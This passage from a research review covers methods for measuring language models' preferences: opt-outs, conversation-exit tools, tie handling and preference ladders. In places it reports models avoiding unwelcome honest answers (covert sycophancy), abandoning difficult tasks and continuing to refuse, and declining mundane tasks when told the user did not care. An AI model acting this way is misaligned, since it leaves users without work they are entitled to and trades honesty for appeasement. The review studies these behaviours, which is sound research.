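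Models were also less likely to choose a question if an honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. With other features held constant, this lowered a question's rating by 310 Elo points, so models would choose it over an otherwise identical question only about 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues describe this as avoidance and call it covert sycophancy.

A forced choice can't establish "avoiding", because the models had to answer one of the two questions and might have been willing to answer both. The difference matters because users normally ask one question at a time, without offering a more agreeable alternative. If models would rather do nothing than give an unwelcome answer, users might get evasive replies, whereas if they would answer either question, the preference might show up only when an agent chooses its own work. Similarly, a negative Elo rating for property work means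 that models chose it less than other occupations, not that they would decline it. Agreement between models doesn't show what they would decline either, since two models with identical rankings could differ on this.

One experiment comes closer to having a zero point. Models chose between two versions of the same task, one always exactly twice as long as the other, such as sorting 40 words or 80. They usually chose the shorter version more often for three tedious tasks, including sorting and converting temperatures, than for creative tasks with equally long answers. This *tedium aversion* was stronger in more capable models, with a correlation of 0.83 among models that always reason before answering. The more capable of these models also tended to choose longer versions of creative tasks.

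Choosing between sorting 40 words and sorting 80 resembles deciding whether to sort 40 more words or stop. A model that picks the shorter list would apparently rather not do the extra work, and one that prefers writing eight metaphors to four seems to prefer writing the extra four to stopping. This gives a zero point for the second half of a task, but it doesn't show whether the model would choose to do the first half. It also assumes that only length matters. Users may find eight metaphors more useful than four, so a model could choose the longer version to be helpful.

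Adding a "do nothing" option to the experiment would distinguish two kinds of tedium aversion. A model that chooses sorting 40 words over sorting 80 might also choose sorting 40 over doing nothing, or it might choose doing nothing over sorting even five words, the shortest list that Wang and colleagues used.

### What changes when the opt-out is fixed at zero

In October 2026, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson combined the two approaches in *Social Priors*. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on documents that described AI users in different ways, such as mostly helping others or mostly exploiting them. They then used the prompt from Wang and colleagues with a pool of 30 creative and 30 tedious tasks, each in versions that differed only in who would benefit. They added an opt-out to the pool and fixed its score at zero. Each model made 2,272 comparisons. The prompt told the model to carry out the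 option it chose, but the researchers measured its choice from the probabilities of the first token.

All of the training lowered the scores of every kind of task compared with the original model. Forced choices between tasks could not have revealed this, because lowering every score by the same amount leaves the choices unchanged. But the opt-out's score is zero by definition, so the same result would appear if training had made opting out more attractive without changing the appeal of the tasks. Including a second reference item, such as copying out one word, could help distinguish these explanations. If the tasks fell relative to "do nothing" but not relative to copying the word, either the opt-out had become more attractive or the model had become less willing to do anything.

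Lower scores could also come from less decisive choices, which would pull every positive score towards zero. The gaps between tasks provide a check on that:

| Benefit to the user compared with | Original model | Model trained on exploitative users |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to a third party | 1.57 | 0.15 |
| Benefit to the model itself | 2.82 | 0.90 |
| Benefit to no one | 2.94 | 1.40 |

The three gaps fell to about 10%, 32% and 48% of their original size. If the choices had only become less decisive, all three would have shrunk by the same proportion, so the model's priorities must have changed too. In a choice between helping the user and helping a third party, the original model would help the user about 83% of the time and the retrained model about 54%. The gaps don't depend on the zero point, so they are stronger evidence than the general fall in scores.

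### Preferred topics at a price

An opt-out compares every task with the same alternative, doing nothing. Another way to measure how strongly a model prefers something is to test what it will give up to get it. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, adapted this idea from research on animals.

The researchers first asked three Claude models what they would most like to talk about. Claude Opus 4 often mentioned consciousness, understanding and creativity. Each model then explored a virtual building with four rooms and 20 letters in each. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model, respectively. The model toured the rooms to learn what each contained before it started. It replied to every letter it opened, so opening one meant doing the work.

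In a third of the sessions, all the rooms were free throughout. In the others, prices or rewards appeared after the model had read four letters:

| Room | Cost to enter | Reward for entering, in other sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite topics | 20 coins | 2 coins |
| Coding problems | 10 coins | 10 coins |
| Repetitive tasks | 10 coins | 10 coins |
| Criticism | 2 coins | 20 coins |

Models that had to pay started with 200 coins, enough to enter the favourite room ten times. Each model had ten sessions in each condition. Tagliabue and Dung found reliable correlations between the topics models named and the ones they chose, though the match was closer for some models and conditions than others. They remain uncertain whether the method measures welfare.

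Choosing favourite topics when they cost ten times as much as the criticism is better evidence of a strong preference than choosing them when both are free. How much better depends on what coins are worth to the model. If it has 200 coins and nothing else to spend them on, paying 20 is hardly a sacrifice. A model might also collect coins because it treats the setting as a game, which would make its preference for a topic look weaker than it is.

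The model could also opt out in the building by returning to the hallway or waiting. Because the rewards were for entering a room, a model could collect 20 coins from the room of criticism without opening a letter there. Counting letters read instead of rooms entered would separate willingness to do the work from interest in the coins. If a model took the reward and left the letters unopened, that would show it preferred doing nothing to answering them, which could not be learned from a ranking of the four rooms.

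## Giving models a way to leave the conversation

An exit option stays open at every turn, unlike an opt-out such as "do nothing", which applies to a single question. A model could start sorting a list of words and leave after being insulted halfway through. Continuing would also be a choice, because the model could have left.

However, staying is weak evidence of a preference. The model may have lost track of an exit that the prompt mentioned 50 messages earlier, or it may stay because leaving would make the user worse off.

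A model that can leave at any turn also has many chances to leave. If it has a probability $p$ of leaving at each turn, the probability that it leaves within $n$ turns is $1-(1-p)^n$. A 1% chance per turn becomes about 10% over ten turns and 40% over fifty, so leaving rates are only comparable between conversations of similar length. Later turns are a selected sample, because they come only from conversations the model hadn't already left.

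### Three kinds of exit

Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, offered models an exit in three ways:

- **A tool.** The model can call a function if it would prefer to switch to a new interaction, with the current one cleared from its context.
- **A string.** The model can write SWITCHCONVERSATION at any time, for the same purpose.
- **An inserted question.** After each response, a message announces a pause for a well-being check. The model answers with one symbol to continue, or another if it has felt disrespected, upset or uncomfortable or would simply prefer to switch. The researchers then delete the exchange from the conversation.

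The tool and the string are standing exits, while the inserted question is closer to an opt-out repeated after every response. The question reminds the model each time that it can leave, but it also mentions discomfort, which may influence the answer. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, occasionally gave the question's formal, scripted style as its reason for choosing to leave.

None of the three methods ended the conversation, and the model was told this in all three, so the choice was hypothetical for a model that understood the instructions. Qwen3-8B often noted in its reasoning that this was only a check. Qwen2.5-7B sometimes didn't understand this. In one case it called the tool 13 times, concluded that its attempts had failed, and wrote the story the user wanted.

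The researchers also gave Qwen2.5-7B a tool that only produced a random word, to see how having a tool affected it. The model used this tool to avoid answering awkward requests. A call to the exit tool could likewise be a way to avoid answering, rather than a sign that the model would prefer another conversation.

### How often models left real conversations

To estimate how often models would leave in ordinary use, Ensign and colleagues took conversations with ChatGPT models from two public collections, WildChat and ShareGPT. Three open-weight models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, wrote a new response to every user message, with the original conversation up to that point as context. A model chose to leave at least once in 0.28% to 32% of conversations, depending on the model, the method and the collection.

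These figures are probably too high, for two reasons. First, the earlier replies in each transcript came from a different model. The researchers tested whether this mattered on separate prompts by inserting a reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 before asking a model whether it wanted to leave. Models left more often after these replies than after their own, in the worst case about four times as often. The cause is unknown. GPT-4 often gave the same one-line refusal, which seemed to make other models leave, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's more varied replies had a similar effect. Imitation doesn't explain the increase either, because the two GPT models seldom chose to leave.

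Second, some apparent exits were mistakes. If a user had been asking for translations, for example, the model might translate the well-being check instead of answering it. In 1,852 (22%) of Qwen2.5-7B's 8,319 apparent exits from WildChat conversations, the model either made this kind of error or mistook the check for information the user had forgotten to supply.

After allowing for both problems, Ensign and colleagues estimate that models would leave between 0.06% and 7% of real conversations. This range is rough because the fourfold correction is the largest they found, so it overcorrects for some models, and the 22% comes from one model and one method. The users also weren't a balanced sample. Qwen2.5-7B left 728 conversations about fish dying from farts, probably all from the same person.

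### BailBench and the effect of wording

The real exits were too repetitive to be useful for comparing models, so Ensign and colleagues sorted them into types and built a synthetic test called BailBench ("bail" is their word for leaving). It has 1,630 prompts in 163 categories. The categories include harmful requests, disgusting topics, users who insist that they are the assistant, and offers to rescue the model from its developer. Each model answered every prompt ten times with each method. The median leaving rate was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open-weight models.

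BailBench is better for comparing models than for estimating how often they would leave in practice, because 1,460 of its prompts are about harm. Its tests are also all single requests, so none include users who turn abusive over time or keep repeating a demand, the cases where a standing exit differs most from an opt-out.

The order of "continue" and "leave" in the inserted question made a large difference for some models. Hermes 3 3B, a small open model with a very high rate of leaving overall, chose to leave in 59% of responses to 59 neutral prompts when "leave" came first and in 11% when "continue" came first. Averaging the two in log-odds gives about 30%, which is still strangely high for prompts chosen to give no reason to leave. Claude 3.5 Haiku's position bias changed with the prompt, favouring the first option on some BailBench prompts and the second on others.

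Ensign and colleagues had avoided the words "end the conversation" because they seemed drastic enough to discourage models from leaving. The phrase lowered leaving rates for some models and methods but raised them for others. Changing the wording mostly affected how often a model left, not which kinds of request it left. Switching between the tool, the string and the inserted question did change which prompts a model left, and moving the inserted question's instructions to the start of the conversation produced another pattern.

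The prompts a model left most often changed with the method, which suggests that the methods measure partly different things rather than only making leaving easier or harder. A leaving rate from one method is therefore a poor basis for saying which conversations a model would rather avoid.

### Leaving is different from refusing

Leaving a conversation, unlike refusing a request, prevents a model from helping with later requests. Ensign and colleagues found that models left without refusing in 0% to 13% of the real conversations. Qwen2.5-7B sometimes chose to leave after a user correctly pointed out a mistake, explaining that it no longer trusted itself to give accurate information. There was nothing to refuse in these conversations, and the model's stated reason for leaving was to protect the user, not that the conversation was unpleasant.

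Models can also refuse a request without leaving the conversation. When a user asked for help hiding the evidence after planting a bomb in a crowded building, a model refused but stayed, apparently so it could try to talk the user out of the plan. Leaving would be a poor measure of discomfort here, because a model that strongly objected to the plan would still have a reason to stay.

A model that uses the tool or the string may write nothing else, so there is no answer to check for a refusal. Ensign and colleagues therefore estimated how often models leave without refusing by multiplying the probability of leaving by the probability of not refusing when no exit was available. This estimate can be wrong if leaving and refusing are related. For example, if a model would both refuse and leave half the time, and do neither the other half, the true rate is zero but the estimate is 25%. The inserted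 question avoids this problem because it comes after the model has answered.

Refusal rates on BailBench did not seem to predict leaving rates across models, but the statistical tests were inconclusive and don't rule out a relationship. Some interventions that made models refuse less often also made them leave more often, which is better evidence that the two behaviours differ.

### Claude with simulated users

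When Anthropic evaluated Claude Opus 4, it gave the model a way to actually end the conversation at any time. Another Claude model played 850 users in 18 categories. In one example, Claude Opus 4 answered an insult with an offer of help, answered a second insult with another offer and a warning that continuing this way wouldn't be productive, and then ended the conversation.

Anthropic measured how often Claude left before the seventh turn. Claude left most often when users asked for harmful content, privacy violations or sexual content, and least often when they wanted help with code, legal advice or an explanation. Anthropic concluded that Claude was generally discerning about when to leave. In the task choices, Claude also usually preferred an opt-out to a harmful task. Training to refuse such requests could explain both results.

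The cutoff affects which categories look worst. A request for extremist content is objectionable from the first message, whereas a user who gradually becomes hostile might not give Claude a reason to leave until turn ten. If the cutoff comes before then, Claude counts as having stayed. A better method would be to follow each conversation to its end and estimate, for each turn, the chance that Claude leaves a conversation that has lasted that long.

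Anthropic chose turn seven because two copies of Claude talking to each other ended their conversation at about that point when they were able to. Those conversations were friendly, so leaving early doesn't always mean that something was wrong, just as people end good conversations when they have nothing more to add.

### Two copies of Claude, with and without an exit

Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 with minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". They nearly always began discussing consciousness and their own existence. When the copies couldn't end the conversation, most conversations had moved on by turn 30 to cosmic unity, effusive gratitude, Sanskrit, strings of emoji or messages that were mostly empty space. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. When the copies could leave, they had the same philosophical discussions and thanked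 each other, but usually said goodbye after about seven turns, before the spiritual exchanges began.

When Claude could end these conversations, it usually did so before reaching the bliss stage, so the bliss may not be what Claude likes to do when nobody gives it a task. Yet when Anthropic showed Claude the transcripts, it described the conversations as positive and suggested that they should continue.

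A conversation that a model can't leave is similar to a forced choice. It shows which continuation the model picks, but not whether it would rather stop. Two models talking to each other must keep producing messages even when they have nothing left to say, and exchanging thanks and emoji is an easy way to do that. Some of this behaviour may therefore result from the conversation continuing past its natural end.

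Later models fit this explanation. Anthropic found blissful endings in 32% of such conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1, but in none with models from the 4.5 generation onwards. Most conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead shrank to exchanges of single emoji. With Claude Mythos Preview, 55% ended in coherent but circular discussion of how the conversation couldn't end. In one of these, a copy promised to send no more symbols and the other thanked it, but the conversation continued with a turtle emoji.

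The comparison doesn't show that Claude Opus 4 disliked the bliss, though. If the copies had a constant one-in-seven chance of stopping at each turn, only about 1% of conversations would reach turn 30, so almost none would get to the spiritual stage, whether or not Claude would have liked it. Offering an exit might also have suggested that the conversation was supposed to end, much as offering "it depends" as an answer can suggest that a question is hard.

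A more direct test would be to let the copies talk without an exit until the spiritual exchanges began, then offer one. If they left at once, they had probably been talking this way only because they couldn't leave. Staying for many more turns, even with an explicit reminder that they could go, would be some evidence that they preferred to continue.

Models sometimes improvise an exit when they don't have one. Anthropic describes an informal test in which a user repeatedly sent Claude Sonnet 3.5 the word "hi". The model warned that it would stop responding and then replied with "[No response]". Claude Mythos Preview instead invented long serial stories, often over 50 to 100 turns, and sometimes tried to get the user to write something different. The model had few alternatives, so the stories alone don't show that it loved writing them.

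### Exits in deployed chatbots

Microsoft's Bing chatbot could already end conversations in 2023. According to versions of its instructions that users posted online, it had to stop responding and leave when a conversation became confrontational, stressful or tense. An automatic filter could also end the conversation. Users complained that conversations ended too often. As Ensign and colleagues point out, the purpose was probably to prevent controversial output rather than to follow the model's preferences.

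Anthropic gave Claude almost the opposite instructions for leaving. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) announced the tool for its consumer chat product, mainly as a precaution in case models have welfare that matters. Claude may leave only if the user asks it to, or as a last resort when several attempts to redirect the user have failed and there is no hope of a productive conversation. It must not leave when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. According to Ensign and colleagues, the instructions also required Claude to warn the user explicitly before leaving. Afterward, the user can immediately start a new chat, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

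Anthropic expected that the vast majority of users would never notice the feature, and its announcement gave no usage figures. A reporter at The Decoder tried to trigger it, but the model continued the conversation (*Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*).

In interviews in 2026, Claude Mythos Preview named the lack of an exit in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as one of its main concerns. During internal use, some copies of the model had also given up on tasks, saying that the work was too difficult and they didn't want to continue, and had kept refusing after several more messages. Claude Code now has the exit, according to the web version of *AI Can Hang Up Now It Still Takes the Abuse*. Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, still asked for the ability to leave abusive users, though it already had that ability, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos Model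 Welfare* (2026). A model can evidently ask for an exit without knowing what its deployed version can do, so such requests are hard to compare with actual use of the exit.

### What an unused exit leaves open

Mehta (2026), in *AI Can Hang Up Now, It Still Takes the Abuse*, tested how closely Claude Sonnet 4.6 follows instructions like those for the deployed tool. Scripted users sent five to eight messages each and never backed down. In 96 conversations, the model could end the conversation and was given a paraphrase of Anthropic's conditions for doing so.

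| What the user does | What the instructions permit | Conversations the model left |
|---|---|---|
| Asks to end the chat | Leaving | 12 of 12 |
| Keeps making a harmful request | Leaving as a last resort | 8 of 16 |
| Insults the model | Leaving as a last resort | 0 of 16 |
| Sends pointless messages in a loop | Not mentioned | 2 of 8 |
| Is rude but stays on task | Not mentioned | 2 of 12 |
| Insists that the model exists to serve | Not mentioned | 0 of 12 |
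| Begs the model not to leave | Not mentioned | 0 of 12 |
| Is in distress | Staying | 0 of 8 |

The model mostly followed the instructions, so most of these rates are weak evidence of what it would do if it were free to choose. Insults are the most interesting case, because it had permission to leave but never did. There were only 16 such conversations, so the true leaving rate could still plausibly be nearly 20%. But the result agrees with Anthropic's interviews with Mythos Preview. Mehta notes that Mythos Preview reported consistently negative feelings about abusive users but usually said it would rather try to help them than leave.

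Mehta also compared these conversations with 112 in which the model had no exit. A separate copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how appeasing the responses were from 1 to 5, without being told which conversations had offered an exit. With an exit available, the rating was 0.47 points higher when users were abusive and 0.44 higher when they kept making harmful requests. An unused exit may therefore change how a model behaves while it stays, much as an unused no-choice option can change what shoppers pick. But the evidence is thin, because the uncertainty intervals for these two increases only just exclude zero, and the average change across all situations was 0.07, which is compatible with no effect.

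Use of the deployed tool is even harder to interpret, because most conversations never meet its conditions. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 does, and the model leaves half of those, so its overall leaving rate is 0.05%. In the other 999 conversations, it is instructed to stay, so the rate would be the same whether it would gladly continue all of them or would leave a fifth of them if allowed.

Removing the instruction to stay can reveal a difference that isn't visible in ordinary use. Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies AI welfare, did something similar with individual tasks in an assessment of Mythos Preview that Anthropic published. The model had described some tasks, including writing upbeat corporate prose, as ones it would do only reluctantly. It did them without protest when a user simply asked. When the prompt added that the user didn't care whether the task got done,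 the model declined many of them, but not other mundane tasks.

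## Which elicitation designs give stable readings

A researcher who offers a model two tasks may want to know which one it prefers (the *direction* of the preference), how strong the preference is, and whether it has a preference at all. A design that measures one of these well can measure the others poorly. Forced choices with the tasks presented in both orders reveal the direction of a clear preference, but they can't show that a model has none. Adding an "equal" option lets the model indicate that it has no preference, but removes many of the choices needed to measure strength.

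### What missing choices can hide

Imagine that a model can answer "metaphors", "sorting" or "equal". In 100 trials it picks the metaphors 30 times, sorting 10 times and "equal" 60 times. The metaphors win 75% of the trials in which it names a task. If the model had to name a task every time, the metaphors could win anywhere from 30 trials to 90, depending on what happened to the 60 ties. With $a$ choices of A, $b$ of B and $t$ abstentions, the bounds are

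$$\frac{a}{a+b+t} \;\le\; P(A \text{ if forced}) \;\le\; \frac{a+t}{a+b+t}$$

Here the bounds are consistent with a clear preference for either task. More trials wouldn't narrow them, because their width equals the abstention rate. If the model picks one task in 75% of the trials where it names a task, that shows which task it prefers only if it abstains in less than a third of all trials. For Llama 3.1 70B, the bounds would be about 2 percentage points wide on the StereoSet bias test and about 92 points wide on the test about who should receive a benefit.

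These bounds hold regardless of why the model abstained, but only if, whenever it named a task, it would have named the same one without "equal" as an option. The experiments with added options give reasons to doubt that, so the true range could be wider.

### Asking with and without the opt-out

A *two-stage design*, which market researchers call dual response, asks about the same options both with and without an opt-out. In *The no-choice option and dual response choice designs* (Brazell, Diener and colleagues, 2006), people first had to choose a product and then chose again with "none" on the list. The first answer shows which product they prefer even if they then pick "none", whereas an ordinary survey would record only the "none". The breast cancer study described earlier asked the question with the opt-out first.

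Either order separates abstention from direction. In the example, the researcher would look at what the model chooses, when forced, in the 60 trials where it had answered "equal":

| Forced choices in the 60 abstaining trials | Metaphors' share of all 100 | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 45 metaphors, 15 sorting | 75% | The same preference, so the model abstained for some other reason |
| 30 metaphors, 30 sorting | 60% | No lean where the model abstained |
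| 10 metaphors, 50 sorting | 40% | The opposite lean where the model abstained |

Brazell and colleagues found little systematic violation of IIA when they added or removed "none". People picked "none" because the products were unattractive more than because the decision was hard. *Dual Response in Conjoint Analysis* (Hung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that people considered their budget only at the second stage, when deciding whether they would buy the product. The choice between products and the decision to buy therefore measure different things, much as choosing to write metaphors rather than sort differs from being willing to write metaphors.

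Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments*, found that the strength of preferences was less stable than their order. They asked 781 Dutch patients with diabetes to choose between lifestyle programmes, with and without an opt-out. The order of importance of the programmes' features was the same in both formats. But patients would pay €44 a year for a general exercise schedule instead of a flexible one without the opt-out, and €19 with it. Two other such amounts did not differ significantly.

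Veldwijk and colleagues also argue against IIA on the grounds that the two programmes in a pair often lost different numbers of people to the opt-out. This is weak evidence, because IIA itself implies that the more popular programme loses more people. The change in what patients would pay is better evidence.

Patients opted out more often when the opt-out stage came before the forced choice, and Veldwijk and colleagues recommend forcing a choice first. Putting the opt-out first also means pressing people who have declined to choose. In *The Effect of Probing "Don't Know" Responses on Measurement Quality and Nonresponse* (Kuha, Butt and colleagues, 2017), interviewers in three European countries repeated a question when someone answered "don't know". This produced an answer about half the time, but these answers were often weaker measures of people's attitudes than those given without pressing.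 If the same holds for models, a choice made after "equal" deserves less weight than one made freely.

A researcher can avoid order effects in a model by asking each version of the question in a fresh conversation, so that the model doesn't remember the first version as a person would. *Improving Patient Preference Elicitation by Applying Concepts From the Consumer Research Field* describes a weaker remedy for people, which is to leave time between the two kinds of question. With fresh conversations, however, the researcher can no longer match individual trials. If the metaphors win 60% of separate forced choices, the researcher can only infer that the 60 ties would have split about evenly, and this inference needs the same assumption as the bounds.

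### Turning ties into scores

With only one menu, a researcher can instead fit a statistical model that treats ties as evidence of how close the options are. In Davidson's model, introduced earlier, the probabilities of A, B and "equal" are in the proportions $v_A : v_B : \nu\sqrt{v_A v_B}$. If a model chooses metaphors 30 times, sorting 10 times and "equal" 60 times, the fitted strengths are in the ratio 3 to 1 and the tie parameter $\nu$ is $60/\sqrt{30 \times 10} \approx 3.46$. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) explains that, among answers that choose A or B, the odds are the same as in a Bradley–Terry model. Davidson's model therefore predicts that metaphors would win 75% of forced choices.

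Rao and Kupper's model of 1967, which Agresti (1992) discusses alongside Davidson's, gives a different answer. It assumes that the chooser names an option only when the difference it perceives exceeds a threshold, which $\theta$ represents:

$$P(A) = \frac{v_A}{v_A + \theta v_B}, \qquad P(B) = \frac{v_B}{v_B + \theta v_A}$$

The same 100 trials now give strengths of 1.96 to 1 and a $\theta$ of 4.58, so the metaphors should win only 66% of forced choices. Both models fit the data perfectly because each has two parameters to match two independent proportions. About 220 forced choices would usually distinguish 66% from 75%. Without them, the estimated strength depends on an assumption about what ties mean.

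People do seem to declare ties more often when two chatbots are closely matched. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. Among pairs of chatbots with enough votes, the median tie rate was 11% overall and 21% for the closest pairs.

Models' ties are harder to interpret. Llama 3.1 70B had a stronger average lean on the benefit test than on StereoSet, yet it abstained much more often there. Fitting Davidson's model to these results gives a $\nu$ of about 36 for the benefit test and 0.06 for StereoSet. These values come from averages over many questions, but averaging is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Researchers should at least fit $\nu$ separately for each topic.

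How ties are treated can also change a ranking. Firth and colleagues note that when every option is compared with every other equally often, Davidson's model ranks them in the same order as a league table that gives two points for a win and one for a tie. A task that often ties with the favourite therefore moves up. Mahajan and colleagues discarded this information by dropping neutral answers from their rankings.

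### How many trials each scoring rule needs

Lee compared three ways of scoring ties in a contest that was closer than 90% of the others. Dropping the ties put the favourite 13.3 points above an even split, a difference that would take 186 judgments to have a 90% chance of detecting. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side reduced the margin to 10.5 points and raised the number of judgments needed to 300. Counting ties against one side reduced the margin to 9.3 points and raised the number needed to 385.

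The gap between 186 and 300 comes mostly from the calculation, so it isn't a good reason to drop ties. The 186 judgments include only decisive votes, and if 21% of votes are ties, collecting that many takes about 236 votes in total. The figure of 300 was calculated as though a vote split in half were as noisy as a full vote. With the correct variance, splitting ties also takes about 236 votes, because both methods then test the same difference in wins against the same amount of noise.

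Dropping ties and splitting them are therefore about equally efficient for finding the direction of a single preference, but they give different estimates of its strength. In the example with 60 ties, the metaphors' share is 75% if the researcher drops the ties and 60% if they split them. Counting every tie against the metaphors gives 30%, which is the lower bound from before, and researchers should not report it as an estimate.

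### Ties that hide a difference

A model can give two answers the same score even when it can detect a difference between them. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers in two ways. When it scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, 59.8% of the pairs tied, partly because it used only about 20 different scores. Only 3.9% tied when it compared the two answers directly, with "tie" as an option.

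In 3,662 pairs, the two items got equal scores when scored separately, although their reference ratings differed. Direct comparison produced a winner in 97.9% of these pairs. Its accuracy was 78.5% overall, rising from 66.3% where the reference ratings differed least to 94.1% where they differed most. Equal scores are therefore poor evidence that a model is indifferent, and so are "yes" answers to separate questions about each of two tasks.

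Direct comparison has the opposite weakness, because it can pick a winner when the options are equally good. The published figures imply that GPT-5's separate scores and the reference ratings both tied on about 520 pairs. GPT-5 declared so few ties in direct comparison that it must have picked a winner in at least 60% of those pairs. Direct comparison is good at identifying which option is rated higher, but a decisive answer doesn't show that the options really differ.

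Instructions can make ties much more common even when the options stay the same. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, gave models increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations when judging answers. In one set of 100 pairs, both answers were correct but one left out or weakened a reasoning step. Two people independently preferred the complete answer in 91 of them. Under the second-strictest instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 79%, with ties making up the rest. Under the strictest instructions, these rates fell to between 11% and 15%, and GPT-5.5's was 2%.

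The strictest version required ties, so its low rates are unsurprising. Even the milder version told the judges to put correctness first, so a judge that ties two correct answers may just be following instructions. Abstention rates in general are hard to interpret for this reason, since a high rate may reflect the instructions more than the options.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish ties between equivalent answers, ties on pairs that people also find too close to judge, and ties on pairs where people see a difference. They could tell these apart because people had judged the same pairs. A model's preferences have no such set of correct answers to check against, but a researcher can include pairs whose results should be predictable. These can be the pairs suggested earlier, in which one option is plainly better, along with pairs that word the same task in two ways, which should tie.

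A two-step procedure restored the judges' ability to distinguish the better answer. The model first summarised each answer, omitting citations but keeping details of the reasoning, and then compared the summaries. It chose the better answer 96.5% to 100% of the time, but the procedure cost five to six times as much. The summaries noted missing steps, so the model may have done part of the judging while writing them.

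### Changing one option by degrees

*Parametric variation* means changing one option gradually to find where the choice switches. If a model prefers writing four metaphors to sorting 40 words, a researcher can shorten the list five words at a time. If the model switches at 15 words, its preference for the metaphors is worth about 25 words of sorting. Strength measured in words is easier to compare across models than log-odds, which also depend on how decisive a model is in general.

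Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models respond consistently to such changes. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a "ladder" of seven steps. They then compared every step with 30 fixed statements, in both orders, using 16 combinations of models and reasoning settings. For each ladder, they modelled the log-odds of choosing step $t$ over statement $c$ as

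$$\alpha + \beta(t-4) + \gamma_c$$

where $\gamma_c$ allows for some statements being harder to beat. The choice switches where this expression is zero, at $t^* = 4 - (\alpha + \gamma_c)/\beta$. With $\alpha + \gamma_c = -0.6$ and $\beta = 0.4$, for example, the switch comes at 5.5, between the fifth and sixth steps.

When the models compared two steps directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But when they compared the steps with an outside statement, only 59.5% of the seven-point curves never fell from one step to the next. This figure ranged from 10.1% for the base version of GLM-4.5, which had no chatbot training, to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' preferences are.

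That pass rate is too harsh because a drop from 90% to 85% counts as a failure, even though the model still clearly prefers the same option. Some drops will also happen by chance. If two neighbouring steps had true win rates of 50% and 55%, and each got 20 independent answers, the better step would come out behind about 32% of the time. The researchers set the temperature to zero, which should reduce this noise. The pass rate is also too lenient, because a model that always rejects the ladder's statement passes without responding to the steps at all. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, but only 58% of its curves showed a statistically reliable trend, compared with 87.4% for the GLM-4.5 base model.

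Other results suggest that the steps do have a fairly regular effect. Ajayi and colleagues fitted their formula to 80% of the comparisons and used it to predict the rest. When the model chose the ladder's statement in only one of two trials, the formula gave that trial the higher probability 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% after they shuffled the steps. It would also help to know how many curves cross 50% more than once, since those curves have no single switching point.

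Reasoning raised the pass rates of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points, but lowered the pass rate of GLM-4.5's chatbot version from 79.5% to 70.7%. Larger models did not consistently do better. The topics of religion and personal freedom produced many more reversals than the protection of life and species. A clean switching point on one topic is therefore weak evidence that another topic will have an equally clean one.

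### One ranking or several

A switching point, like a Bradley–Terry score, is easiest to interpret if the choices all come from a single ranking. Averaging over several consistent rankings can produce inconsistent results. Suppose a model uses each of these rankings a third of the time: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. It will then choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

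Chawla and colleagues model this with a mixture in which the model uses ranking $k$ with probability $\pi_k$:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{e^{\theta_{ik}}}{e^{\theta_{ik}} + e^{\theta_{jk}}}\right]$$

The term $\alpha_k$ is the share of choices made at random, which Chawla and colleagues added because models sometimes describe their choices as random. It can be used to estimate from forced choices how often a model has no preference, but only with many pairs, because a single win rate of 75% could come from a moderate preference with no random choices or from a model that chooses at random half the time and otherwise always picks the metaphors.

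Chawla and colleagues tested the mixture by withholding a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicting the choices in those pairs. In most combinations of model and task, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking, with or without random choices. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and for guessing which isotope has the longer half-life, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

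The factual tasks show that a model can have several fitted rankings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population among 50 US cities in two of its fitted rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion about Denver. The number of rankings is also uncertain. The fit allowed at most five, and its estimates became unreliable in simulations with five rankings, so the estimate of 4.89 rankings for DeepSeek-R1 on moral dilemmas is mainly evidence that one ranking is too few. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that random variation shared between similar items, such as two recordings of the same symphony, could look like extra rankings.

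Choices can show a clear preference on average even when many individual choices don't match it. If this happens because the model's ranking of the options changes between conversations, choices within a conversation should agree more than choices from different conversations. Checking this would test the explanation more directly than a better fit would, though earlier answers could also produce this agreement by influencing later ones.

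### The designs compared

| Design | Direction | Strength | Whether there is a preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice in both orders | Good for clear preferences, unreliable for near-ties | Specific to that menu | Cannot show that there is none |
| Neutral option, ties dropped | Only for trials where the model chose | Only for trials where the model chose | Abstention rate mixes several causes |
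| Neutral option with a tie model | Good if few answers are ties | Depends on the model of ties | Informative if ties track closeness |
| Two-stage design | Available for every trial | Can differ between the stages | Separates abstaining from leaning, but not the reasons for abstaining |
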